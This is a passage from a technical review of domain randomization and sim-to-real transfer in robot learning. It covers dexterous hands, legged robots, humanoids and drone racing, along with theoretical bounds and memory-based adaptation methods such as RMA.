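A more serious concern is that some of ADR's advantage could come from a lucky random seed. Handa and colleagues noticed that policies trained with identical randomization but different seeds performed quite differently on the real hand, and they tested one policy of each kind at length. They suspect that many policies are equally good in simulation but not in reality. Luck could also affect OpenAI's results, since each row in its tables represents one policy.

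Neither policy did as well on the real hand as in simulation, where the hand-tuned one averaged about 35 targets. The hardware was fragile. Cables burned out, and the thumb had a loose connection during most of the trials. Handa and colleagues were surprised that the policies worked so well despite this fault.

### Hand projects in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ADR for this task. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) reuses the DeXtreme training set-up to study whether typical human hand postures can guide a policy's early attempts. Each version trains with ADR for two billion simulation steps, repeated with five random seeds, which shows how much results vary by chance better than a single run would.

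Other recent projects use fixed ranges and fit them to the task. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a hand inserts a peg into a hole and balances a ball on a plate, with the peg's mass varying from 30 to 40 grams and the ball's from 50 to 250 grams. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies joint stiffness and damping by factors from 0.3 to 3, the same limits OpenAI used for damping in 2018. Its program draws these factors once for each parallel simulator and keeps them throughout training, rather than redrawing them each episode. With enough parallel simulators, the policy still trains on a wide variety of hands.

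Calibration now often comes before randomization. *Ego2Real* (2026), which trains two hands to work together from first-person demonstrations, first identifies the hands' parameters and sets the motors' zero positions. It then randomizes delays, joint offsets and couplings between joints to cover the remaining errors. Training starts with reduced gravity, which gradually increases to normal, and random pushes begin once the policy is accurate enough.

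Randomization can also help a policy work on a hand it has never trained on. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), policies train on three types of hand and then control a fourth. When the fourth was the Shadow Hand, randomization raised the score from 80.1 to 85.7. This gain is modest compared with the one in OpenAI's block task, where the real hand achieved almost nothing without randomization.

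*Aero Hand Open* (2026) presents an openly available tendon-driven hand. The training program drew random values for the cube's friction and mass, but another part of the code overwrote them before they reached the simulator, so every policy trained with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a mass of 69.2 grams. The researchers noticed this and list both values as fixed. Muratore and colleagues advise randomizing something visible so that an engineer can check it by eye, but this would not have caught the error because friction and mass are not visible. The researchers transferred the learned controller to the real hand unchanged, but they retuned the scaling of the cable commands and the resting pose on the real hand.

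## Walking and flying robots: how much randomization they need

OpenAI's robot hand achieved almost nothing on real hardware without randomization, but some walking robots have done well without it. Researchers disagree about what makes a gait learned in simulation work on a real robot. Some credit randomized physics, while others credit accurate models of the motors and delays, or a well-designed controller. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) treats these as complementary, and Scheuch likewise concludes that successful transfer typically combines several techniques. How much each one contributes remains an open question.

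### Motors and delays on the Minitaur

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, to gallop and trot. At first they used the standard motor model in the Bullet physics simulator. The policy learned only a slow walk in simulation, and the real robot fell over immediately.

They found two main errors. The first was in the motors. Bullet chose each motor's torque so that the joint met a target condition at the end of the time step, which kept the simulated motors stable even with very strong corrections. The real motor controller reacts to the current angle and speed, so strong corrections can make it oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced Bullet's model with one based on the physics of an electric motor:

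$$I = \frac{V - K_t\,\dot q}{R}, \qquad \tau = f(I)$$

*V* is the applied voltage, $\dot q$ the motor's speed, *R* its resistance and $K_t$ a constant from the data sheet. The function *f* converts the current *I* into torque and flattens at high currents, as the real motor's torque does. When the simulation used a linear function instead, the real robot often sank to the ground under controllers that worked in simulation.

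The other error was delay. Bullet delivered sensor readings instantly, but on the robot they reached the policy 15 to 19 milliseconds late. A very simple control loop shows why this matters:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\delta)$$

The loop corrects an error *x* with strength *k*, but it acts on a measurement δ seconds old. The error dies away only if *k*δ is less than π/2. Without a delay, any positive *k* works. With a delay of 17 milliseconds, *k* must stay below about 92 per second, and a stronger correction makes the error grow. Training without delay does not teach a policy to stay below this limit.

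Tan and colleagues then compared three ways of training the trot. For each, they trained 100 controllers, picked the three with the highest simulated return and ran each one three times on the robot. Controllers trained in the original simulator did badly on the robot, and adding random pushes during training didn't fix this. Controllers trained with pushes in the improved simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Leaving either the motor model or the delay out of the improved simulator made the controllers fail.

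This is strong evidence for accurate modelling, but the experiment didn't test full parameter randomization in the original simulator. Tan and colleagues report only that pushes and randomized parameters had similar effects in their other experiments. Accurate modelling and randomization also overlap, since Tan and colleagues varied the delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds after adding it to the simulator.

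### What randomization added

Randomization still helped on the real robot with the improved simulator. Tan and colleagues set each range according to how well they knew the quantity. They had taken a Minitaur apart and weighed the pieces, so they varied mass by only 20 percent. They had estimated the moments of inertia from the shape of the parts, so they varied those by 50 percent. They also varied the battery voltage, because it depends on the charge.

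The best controllers combined randomization with an observation of only four numbers: the robot's tilt in two directions and how fast each tilt was changing. In all nine runs, the robot trotted more than three metres and stayed upright for the whole run of about six seconds. Adding the eight motor angles to the observation improved the return in simulation but lowered it on the robot. Tan and colleagues suggest that with twelve numbers, the real readings are less likely to resemble those seen in training.

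The learned gaits were also efficient. The gallop reached 1.18 metres per second on the real robot, close to the 1.21 of a gait hand-tuned by experts, and used 35 percent less power. Across a range of simulated test conditions, controllers trained with randomization performed more consistently but had a lower average return. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend using randomization only when necessary.

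### Walking without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) tested whether dynamics randomization was necessary. They used the Laikago, a four-legged robot from Unitree. An earlier team had needed randomization and further adaptation on the real Laikago to get similar gaits to work. Xie and colleagues trained policies to trot and to pace (swing both legs on one side together) with all the simulator's physical parameters fixed, and the policies still worked on the real robot.

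They then increased one difficulty at a time until the robot could no longer stay upright for ten seconds. The table gives the largest value of each difficulty that the robot tolerated.

| Difficulty | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra load | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
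| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulated values are averages over three policies, while the real values come from one policy per gait. The test also did not account for whether the robot kept to the commanded speed. Even so, the policies tolerated much larger errors than the simulator was likely to have. The real delay was usually under 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically accurate to within five percent.

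Xie and colleagues also found two design choices that randomization couldn't rescue. One was to remove the body's velocity from the policy's observation. The pacing robot then couldn't control its sideways motion and often fell over. The other was to make the joints stiffer. The policy sends each joint a target angle, and the motor controller turns it into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

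At the usual stiffness of $k_p$ = 40, an unexpected error of 0.1 radians changes the torque by 4 newton-metres. At $k_p$ = 160, the same error changes it by 16 newton-metres, so a foot that lands slightly early or late disturbs the robot much more. The stiff trotting policies and the pacing policies without velocity failed on the real robot. Randomizing mass, inertia, stiffness and delay did not change these outcomes.

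In simulation, randomization even made these poorly designed policies less robust in most tests. For pacing without velocity, the largest tolerable load fell from 18 to 9 kilograms and the largest sideways push from 22 to 13 newtons. The tolerable delay rose from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but this was of little use because the robot's delay was only 4 milliseconds. With the better design, a randomized trotting policy still worked but reached 0.9 metres per second instead of 1.1.

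Randomization clearly helped only with delay. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, the policy tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds instead of 17, in simulation and on the real robot. This may partly explain why Tan and colleagues benefited more from randomization. The Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds would have been at the limit of what the Laikago policies trained without randomization could handle.

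The results on observations are harder to reconcile. Tan's Minitaur policies transferred better with fewer measurements, and the robot could trot without motor angles as input. Xie's pacing policy for the Laikago failed without sideways velocity, which it evidently needed to balance. Using fewer measurements therefore doesn't improve transfer in general.

### How far Xie's conclusion reaches

Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient "in some settings". They studied only one robot with moderate gaits, mostly on flat floors. They expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping, and noted that other robots had needed additional measures, such as a better motor model for the ANYmal and randomized delays for the Minitaur.

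The transfer also took work outside the simulator. The researchers tuned the joint stiffness by trial and error, smoothed the motor commands and updated the joint targets every 4 milliseconds instead of the 26 used in training. When the real robot drifted, they corrected its velocity estimate with a manual offset.

Training also included random disturbances. Reinforcement learning explores by adding noise to actions, and here the noise on each target angle had a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians. At a stiffness of 40, that amounts to a random torque of about 3.3 newton-metres at every joint. Campanaro and colleagues later used random joint torques in place of most other randomization. Some of the robustness that Xie and colleagues found in their "unrandomized" policies may therefore come from exploration noise. Their experiment shows that a well-designed controller can do without varied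 masses and delays, but not that it can do without any variation during training.

### Rough ground and adaptive terrain

Engineers can measure the robot but not every outdoor surface it will walk on. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy for the four-legged ANYmal to cross rough ground using joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body instead of cameras.

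The researchers used methods from both sides of the dispute. Their simulator included a neural network that imitates the ANYmal's motors, and they randomized ground friction, external forces and sensor noise. They found that this wasn't enough on rough terrain, so they gave the policy a memory of the last two seconds and used a training method that uses privileged information, such as the true shape of the ground, which only the simulator can provide. They also added a program that adjusts the terrain to the policy's skill. Rapid motor adaptation, a related method for legged robots, also relies on memory.

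The program describes each terrain by a list of numbers *c*, such as the height of a step. It measures how well the policy π copes with a terrain by the share of time steps in which the robot moves in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second:

$$\text{Tr}(c,\pi) = \Pr\left(v_{\text{commanded direction}} > 0.2\ \text{m/s}\right)$$

The program aims for terrains with a value between 0.5 and 0.9, which are neither too easy nor too hard. It uses a particle filter, which keeps a set of terrains and runs the policy on each of them several times. The filter then copies the terrains that often fall within this range, drops the others and shifts the parameters of some copies to neighbouring values. If the policy scores 0.95 on 5-centimetre steps, 0.7 on 12-centimetre steps and 0.2 on 20-centimetre steps, the filter keeps only the 12-centimetre steps, and the next set might contain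 steps of 11 and 13 centimetres.

ADR also makes training harder as the policy improves, but it works differently.

| | ADR | Lee's terrain program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Values calibrated on the real robot | Terrains drawn from preset bounds, or almost flat ones |
| What changes | The limits of each range | A set of complete terrain descriptions |
| Easy settings | Stay in the range | Drop out, though the program replays some earlier terrains |
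| Combinations | Draws each parameter independently | Can keep a good combination and drop a bad one |
| Measuring difficulty | Special episodes at the edge of a range | Ordinary training episodes |

ADR's starting point suits a quantity with one true value, such as the mass of a finger, but stairs have no single true height to calibrate. Lee's program can also keep steps that are high but wide while dropping those that are both high and narrow. Like ADR, it depends on thresholds that an engineer chooses and measures difficulty only in simulation.

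Lee and colleagues tested the terrain program in simulation, using policies with access to privileged information. They trained five policies with the program and five on terrains drawn uniformly from the full range. The second group had much lower success rates because many of its terrains were too hard, and the robot fell before it could learn anything. OpenAI saw the same problem with fixed wide ranges, as did Tiboni and colleagues.

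The final policy was trained only on rigid terrain, but on the real robot it crossed mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while an earlier hand-designed controller averaged about 0.20 on both and failed in vegetation. The robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying ten kilograms, a load it had never carried in training. Two ANYmals also completed four one-hour missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in underground settings, and the walking controller never failed. The missions were demanding, but nobody deliberately chose disturbances to make the robots fall, as someone attacking a walking controller would.

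The field trials tested the whole system, so they can't show how much randomized friction or the motor model contributed. They do, however, limit the conclusions that can be drawn from Xie's experiment. A robot that walks only on flat floors doesn't need varied terrain in training, but a policy trained only on flat floors would have had little chance to learn to lift its feet over a step it can't see.

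### Humanoids and several physics engines

Tan, Xie and Lee used different robots, simulators and tasks, so their results can't show which technique matters most. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, made the same criticism of research on two-legged walking. They compared the main techniques on a single humanoid, in simulation and on hardware, changing one thing at a time. They tested dynamics randomization, random pushes, and models of noise, bias and delay, along with design choices such as which measurements the policy receives, how much measurement history it gets and how large its network is. Comparing randomization ranges alone would leave out a major cause, because Xie's experiment had already shown that a design choice can determine whether transfer succeeds.

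Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, question whether randomizing parameters can be enough. Each simulator computes contacts and advances time in its own way, and changing a mass or a friction coefficient does not change those methods. They therefore trained one policy in three simulators at once, Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis. They matched the robot, friction and motor settings as closely as possible, so that the remaining differences came mainly from the physics engines.

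The simulated humanoid had to imitate 14 recorded human motions. An attempt failed if the average position error of its body parts ever exceeded half a metre. Lei and colleagues also tested the policies in MuJoCo, a fourth simulator that none of the policies had trained in. The table shows success rates without parameter randomization.

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
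|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

Scores were low outside the training simulator even though all the simulators model the same robot with nearly the same settings. A policy can apparently overfit to how a simulator computes contact as well as to a wrong friction value.

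The benefit of combining simulators is less clear. The gain of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo that Lei and colleagues emphasize is over Isaac Sim alone, the worst of the three simulators. Isaac Gym alone came within 6.4 points of the combination and took 2.1 seconds per training iteration, compared with 5.0 for all three together.

For one basketball-inspired motion, they also compared the combination of simulators to ordinary parameter randomization. Policies trained with randomization in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded every time. A policy trained in Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim together also succeeded in only 10 percent of attempts, so the improvement appeared only when Genesis was added.

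Lei and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument. They measure a simulator by its largest error over all states and actions, and they assume that some mixture of the simulators is closer to reality than any one of them. When real physics is deterministic, this assumption can only hold if the simulators are wrong in different situations. Suppose one simulator is exact for sliding feet but two centimetres off for impacts, and another is exact for impacts but two centimetres off for sliding. An equal mixture is off by one centimetre on average in both cases, which halves the largest error. If both simulators are two centimetres off for impacts, mixing them doesn't reduce that error.

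Lei and colleagues combined several simulators with ordinary randomization and report that every deployment on a real Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded. They don't state the number of trials or compare the policy with one trained in a single simulator, so the real-world result doesn't show that the extra simulators were needed.

*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also used a G1. With a depth camera in its head, the robot learned to catch itself when pushed, soften a fall and stand up again. The table compares what this project and two of the earlier ones varied.

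| | Robot and motors | Surroundings | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Mass, inertia, motor strength and friction, battery, delay | Friction from 0.5 to 1.25, pushes of 130 to 220 newtons | Bias and noise in the tilt readings |
| Lee and colleagues | A learned motor model | Friction, outside forces, adaptive terrain | Noise |
| Azulay and colleagues | Occasional loss of torque in some joints | Friction, bounciness, pushes, slopes and stairs | Missing pixels, hidden areas, small camera movements |

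Azulay and colleagues put most of the variation into the surroundings and the camera images. They had only nine recordings of people falling and getting up, all on flat ground, so the policy had to learn from the randomized terrain how to use its arms and legs on stairs. They report that the policy worked on the real G1 on a variety of terrains without further training. Xie and colleagues likewise accept that policies for difficult ground need a randomized environment, even if the robot's own parameters can stay fixed. Other humanoid projects, such as *HuMBLE*, still vary the robot itself.

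Data recorded on the robot can also be used to learn a correction to the simulated robot's actions, as ASAP does. *Learning Humanoid Control from Simulation to Real to Simulation* (He, 2025) reports that ASAP made a G1 more agile than domain randomization or system identification did.

### Measured errors in drone racing

In drone racing, pilots fly drones through a series of gates at close to the drones' maximum speed. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, a drone that estimates its speed and position with onboard sensors. They trained its policy in simulation but corrected the simulator with data from real flights.

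The corrections are residual models, which predict only the part that the simulator gets wrong:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)$$

To fit *r*, a program compares each recorded movement with the simulator's prediction and stores the difference. Swift's model of aerodynamic errors used nearest neighbours, a method that finds the most similar recorded moments and averages their differences. For errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and speed, the team used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. A Gaussian process can supply a different plausible error for each simulated flight. This is also a kind of randomization, but its spread is based on measurements instead of an engineer's guess.

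Racing is well suited to this approach. The drone flies the same course repeatedly and never touches the ground, so an error recorded on one lap is likely to recur on the next. Lee's ANYmal had no recordings of the mud it was about to cross. A very cautious policy would also be of little use in a race, and both Tan and Xie found that randomization can reduce performance.

Swift raced three human champions, two of whom had won world titles in international leagues. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time on the track, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. The races show that a policy trained in a simulator corrected with real data can compete at this level, where small errors in speed or position can lose a race. They don't show how much the residual models contributed, because the champions raced only the complete system.

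## How policies with memory adapt to the machine they are on

A policy trained with domain randomization never receives the simulator's parameter values, but the robot's movements depend on them. A policy with memory can therefore infer something about these values from the robot's recent movements and choose its next actions accordingly. This is called implicit adaptation because the behaviour changes during deployment while the network's weights stay the same. The policies for Peng's pushing arm and Lee's ANYmal both had memory, but Valassakis and colleagues gained nothing by adding it to their arm's policy.

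### What a policy can infer from its own movements

Take the block that has to slide to a mark about one metre away, on a table whose friction coefficient lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. With a single shove and no knowledge of the friction, even the best choice of speed can miss by 40 centimetres. Suppose now that the policy can shove twice. It begins with a gentle shove at half a metre per second, after which the block slides a distance of

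$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where *v* is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The slide is 4.2 centimetres long on the most slippery table and 1.8 on the roughest. If the policy remembers where the block was before, it can work out the friction from this distance and pick the right speed for the second shove. After a slide of 2.1 centimetres, for example, the coefficient must be about 0.6. An error of one millimetre in measuring the slide changes this estimate by about five percent, so the second shove misses by about five centimetres.

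A policy without memory receives only the block's current position. If the starting distance varies between episodes, that position doesn't show how far the block has just slid, so the policy has to use the same compromise speed on every table.

Engineers give a policy memory in two main ways. A recurrent network, such as the widely used long short-term memory (LSTM), keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it at every step. Other networks take a window of recent observations and actions as input. In both cases, training favours policies that use evidence about friction from past observations and actions, because they earn a higher average return over the randomized simulators, so nobody has to program the policy to estimate friction.

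Gathering evidence has a cost, because the gentle shove takes time and hardly moves the block. In a long episode, this cost matters less.

### Latent Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem, consists of states, actions, a reward function and dynamics. If a policy trains on only one such process and observes its full state, memory does not help it, because the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

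A latent Markov decision process adds a hidden draw. It consists of a set $\mathcal{U}$ of ordinary processes with the same states and actions, and a probability distribution ν over this set. At the start of each episode, chance selects one process, which stays in place until the episode ends. The policy doesn't receive the result of the draw. Domain randomization has exactly this form when the program draws the parameters once per episode. The best policy is again the one with the highest average return, and it can use the entire history of an episode of *H* steps. That history contains evidence about the hidden process. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate *M*, with dynamics $P_M$, after *t* steps is

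$$p(M \mid \text{history}) \propto \nu(M)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P_M(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$$

The best policy needs only these probabilities, the current state and the time left. A recurrent network doesn't calculate the probabilities with the formula, but its hidden state can hold a rough substitute for them.

An extreme case shows how much memory can help. In half of the simulators, a motor runs in reverse, so the command that normally turns a joint left turns it right. The joint springs back to the middle after every command, and each turn to the left earns one point. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a policy without memory earns 500 points on average, whatever it does. A policy with memory can try one command, observe which way the joint turns, and earn at least 999.

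### How much return a hidden environment can cost

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues used this model to calculate how much return a policy can lose because it doesn't know which environment it is in. They define the loss as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{M^*} - V^{\pi}_{M^*}$$

where $M^*$ is the real environment, $V^{\pi}_{M^*}$ is the expected return of the policy π in it, and $V^{*}_{M^*}$ is the return of the best possible policy for it. Unlike the performance gap, this loss is large for a robot that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality. If each step earns at most one point, the loss can't exceed *H*.

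They proved upper bounds for the best randomized policy in three settings. The notation *O*(…) leaves out constant factors.

| Simulators in the set | Extra assumption | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| *M*, clearly different | For any two, some action in some state has outcome probabilities that differ by at least δ | $O\left(DM^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4\right)$ |
| *M*, possibly very similar | None | $O\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$ |
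| Infinitely many | Returns change smoothly near the real environment | $O\left(D\sqrt{d_e H\log(H\mathcal{N})}\,/\,\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)+L\epsilon\right)$ |

*S* is the number of states, and *D* is an upper bound on the average number of steps a robot needs to get from any state to any other. When the simulators are clearly different, the loss grows only with the cube of the logarithm of *H*, so it barely increases in longer episodes. In the other two settings, it grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so an episode four times as long has about twice the total loss and half the loss per step. Chen and colleagues also proved that this square root is unavoidable in general, because for any policy there is a set of *M* simulators in which it can lose at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

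The setting with infinitely many simulators is more realistic because a friction coefficient can take any value in its range. In the bound for this setting, $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how varied the simulators are, and *L* measures how quickly the return changes with distance from the real environment. The denominator contains $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$, the probability that training draws a simulator within a distance ε of the real one. Widening the ranges lowers this probability and so loosens the bound. Doubling the width of ten independent uniform ranges, for example, lowers it by a factor of about a thousand. The actual loss may grow less because the bound is only an upper limit, but the bound still gives a theoretical reason not to randomize more than necessary.

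### How the proof works

Nobody knows in detail what the best randomized policy does, so Chen and colleagues compared it with a simpler learner they could analyse. Suppose some policy with memory loses at most *C* points in every simulator in the set. The best randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most *C*. With *M* equally likely simulators, its losses add up to at most *MC*. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most *MC*.

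It remains to construct such a learner. If the simulators are clearly different, the learner can work by elimination:

1. It picks two candidate simulators and finds the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
2. It returns to that state and repeats the action until it has enough results.
3. It discards the candidate that explains the results less well, and starts again with another pair.
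4. Once only one candidate remains, it follows the best policy for that simulator until the episode ends.

The search takes a nearly fixed number of steps, which is why the loss hardly grows with *H*.

If some simulators are very similar, telling them apart could take the whole episode. In that case, the learner starts with the candidate that has the highest predicted reward and follows the best policy for it. It drops the candidate only when the accumulated prediction errors are too large to be chance. A wrong candidate does little harm as long as its predictions are accurate. This learner loses at most on the order of $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and multiplying by $M$ gives the bound in the table.

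These learners serve only to prove that a good adaptive policy exists. The best randomized policy must do at least as well on average. The argument requires memory, because a learner that doesn't store its results can't use them to eliminate anything. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to *H*, as it does with the reversed motor.

### What the bounds assume

Most importantly, the theorems assume that the real environment is one of the simulators in the set. If the real robot has play in its gears and none of the simulators models it, the bounds don't apply, and the learner in the proof would either discard every candidate or settle on a wrong one.

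The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other. Chen and colleagues consider this natural for tasks such as moving a robot arm, which can quickly return to an earlier position. But a hand that has dropped a cube can't pick it up again, and a walking robot may not be able to get up after a fall. They show that without this assumption, the loss can be on the order of *H*. In such a task, a single failed experiment can ruin the rest of the episode.

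The bounds also describe the best policy that exists, which reinforcement learning may not find, as perhaps happened with Valassakis's recurrent networks.

Finally, the proofs require a finite number of states and actions. Xu and Tran write that, to their knowledge, every known bound of this kind for domain randomization requires at least a finite number of actions. The motor voltage in their pendulum experiment, however, varied continuously. Because the number of actions doesn't appear in the upper bounds, a controller could choose from a fine grid of voltages instead, but the theorems would then compare it only with the best policy on the same grid.

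Even when all the assumptions hold, the bounds are too large to serve as a guarantee. With *D* = 10 and *M* = 100, the bound for similar simulators is $10{,}000\sqrt{H}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is below the trivial limit of *H* only for episodes of more than 100 million steps, or over eleven days at 100 actions per second. The bounds are useful for understanding how the loss grows and why memory matters, but not for predicting how a particular robot will perform.

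### OpenAI's tests for adaptation

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether their Rubik's cube policy, an LSTM trained with ADR, adapts during a trial. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Flips became faster after the first until they averaged about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. Failures were most common at the start.

The averages for time include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, the most difficult simulators would have dropped out early, and the average would have fallen even for a policy that didn't adapt. The starting position may explain some of the improvement, because each trial began with the cube in a random position and the hand later held it in a better one. The researchers also made one of three changes after the 10th and 30th flips, which gives a better test of adaptation:

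- They wiped the policy's memory and left everything else unchanged. The next flip took longer, though the increase was much smaller than the initial delay. Failures stayed close to zero.
- They kept the memory but redrew all the randomized physical parameters. Flips again took longer at first and then became faster. The hand failed more often than after a wipe, probably because the policy was still acting on what it had inferred about the old parameters.
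- They disabled a random joint. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The policy never quite caught up with trials in which a joint had been disabled from the beginning, and those trials never matched the ones with an intact hand.

The memory wipe is the most informative test because it left the physics and the cube's position unchanged. It shows that the policy's speed in simulation depended on its memory. The effect was small, which suggests that much of the initial 1.6 seconds came from the awkward starting position. The test can't show which memories mattered, because a wipe removes any stored information about friction along with information about how the cube was moving a moment earlier.

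Akkaya and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation and didn't compare the policy with one trained the same way but without memory, so the tests can't show how much adaptation contributed to success on the real hand. On the real hand, they noticed that it was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial and after getting stuck on a face for several seconds. They suspect that the policy hadn't yet gathered information about the cube's dynamics early in the trial and had lost it after getting stuck, but they didn't measure either effect.

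### Reading parameters from the hidden state

The researchers also tested whether the policy's memory contained information about physical parameters. They trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict from the policy's internal state whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand handled the cube, their accuracy rose to more than 80 percent for the cube's size but only to between 50 and 60 percent for its mass.

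Another probe classified the cube's size into one of eight equal intervals. Random guessing corresponds to an uncertainty of three bits. Within five seconds, the uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing eight possibilities to four, then levelled off. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs. They explain the poor results for mass the same way, since mass affects the task less than size does.

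Some of these results have a simpler explanation. The size of a cube affects how far apart the fingers are when they hold it, so a probe could also read the size from the memory of a policy that only remembers finger positions. The probes show that the memory contains the information, but not that the policy uses it.

The team repeated the size test with four policies for the simpler block task. Accuracy rose from 68 percent for the policy with the narrowest ADR ranges to 75, 79 and 83 percent for those with wider ranges. The increase is consistent with the idea that varied training encourages adaptation, but the policies with wider ranges also trained longer, which could also explain it.

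### Rapid motor adaptation

OpenAI left it to training to determine what the memory should hold. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used a more explicit design, rapid motor adaptation, for the Unitree A1, which weighs about 12 kilograms. It uses privileged information and has three stages:

1. An encoder *E* compresses 17 numbers from the simulator into eight. The 17 numbers describe the mass and position of the load, the strength of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder together with the walking policy, which receives the eight numbers as an extra input.
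2. A second network, the adaptation module φ, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's states and actions over the last half second. The simulator provides the correct answers.
3. On the real robot, the adaptation module takes the place of the encoder.

In symbols, with $e_t$ for the 17 numbers, $x_t$ for the robot's state and $a_t$ for its action:

$$z_t = E(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad \hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1}, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

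The module doesn't have to recover the physical parameters. For example, a heavy load and weak motors can both make the legs sag, and if the same correction works for both, the module doesn't need to tell them apart.

Kumar and colleagues trained the module on data from a robot that walked using the module's own estimates, which were bad at first. If the robot had used the correct values instead, the module would have seen only smooth walking and could have failed as soon as the real robot stumbled. The first stage of training took about 24 hours on an ordinary desktop computer with one graphics processor, and the second took three hours. On the robot, the walking policy runs 100 times per second and the module only ten, which suits the A1's small onboard computer.

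They compared several policies in simulation, using three training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Policy | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct eight numbers from the simulator | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Plain randomization without memory | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Direct estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the module off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
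| Eight numbers optimized from trial runs | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

Rapid motor adaptation came within three percentage points of a policy that was given the correct parameter values, and it beat plain randomization by eleven points. The test put the method that needs trial runs at a particular disadvantage because the program redrew the parameters about once per second. These changes within an episode also go beyond the latent Markov decision process, in which the environment stays the same for the whole episode.

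The real A1 carried up to 12 kilograms, twice the largest load in training, with a high success rate. With the module off and a load of more than 8 kilograms, it rarely fell but didn't move forward. With the module on and plastic over its feet, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 percent of attempts. In one recorded crossing, two of the eight estimated numbers changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the floor was slippery. This is more direct evidence of adaptation on a real machine than OpenAI's simulated trials provide.

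However, turning off the module is not a fair substitute for plain randomization, because the walking policy had learned to rely on the module's output. In simulation, the policy with the module off did worse than one trained without any such input. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues measured their method's advantage over plain randomization only in simulation. They also tried a single network that received the history directly. They report that it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, but they give no figures.

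### Learning from a teacher with privileged information

Rapid motor adaptation is a form of teacher–student training. A teacher policy trains with privileged information, and a student learns to reproduce the teacher's actions or internal signals from the data that the real sensors provide. Lee's ANYmal learned to cross rough ground this way, and Yin's camera policy does the same with images.

The method splits a hard learning problem into two easier ones. The teacher doesn't have to infer anything hidden, so it uses reinforcement learning only to learn how to move. The student then receives a correct answer at every step, a much clearer training signal than a return at the end of an episode.

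But a teacher that already knows the friction gains nothing by testing it. In the block example, the teacher gives one shove at the right speed for each table, so a student that copies it has no example of a gentle test shove to learn from. Before the block has moved, the student can't tell the tables apart, so it learns an average of the teacher's speeds. A recurrent policy trained directly by reinforcement learning can discover the test shove, because it leads to a higher return. The lack of a test matters less for walking, where every step provides evidence about the ground anyway.

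### Context-aware policies on a real arm

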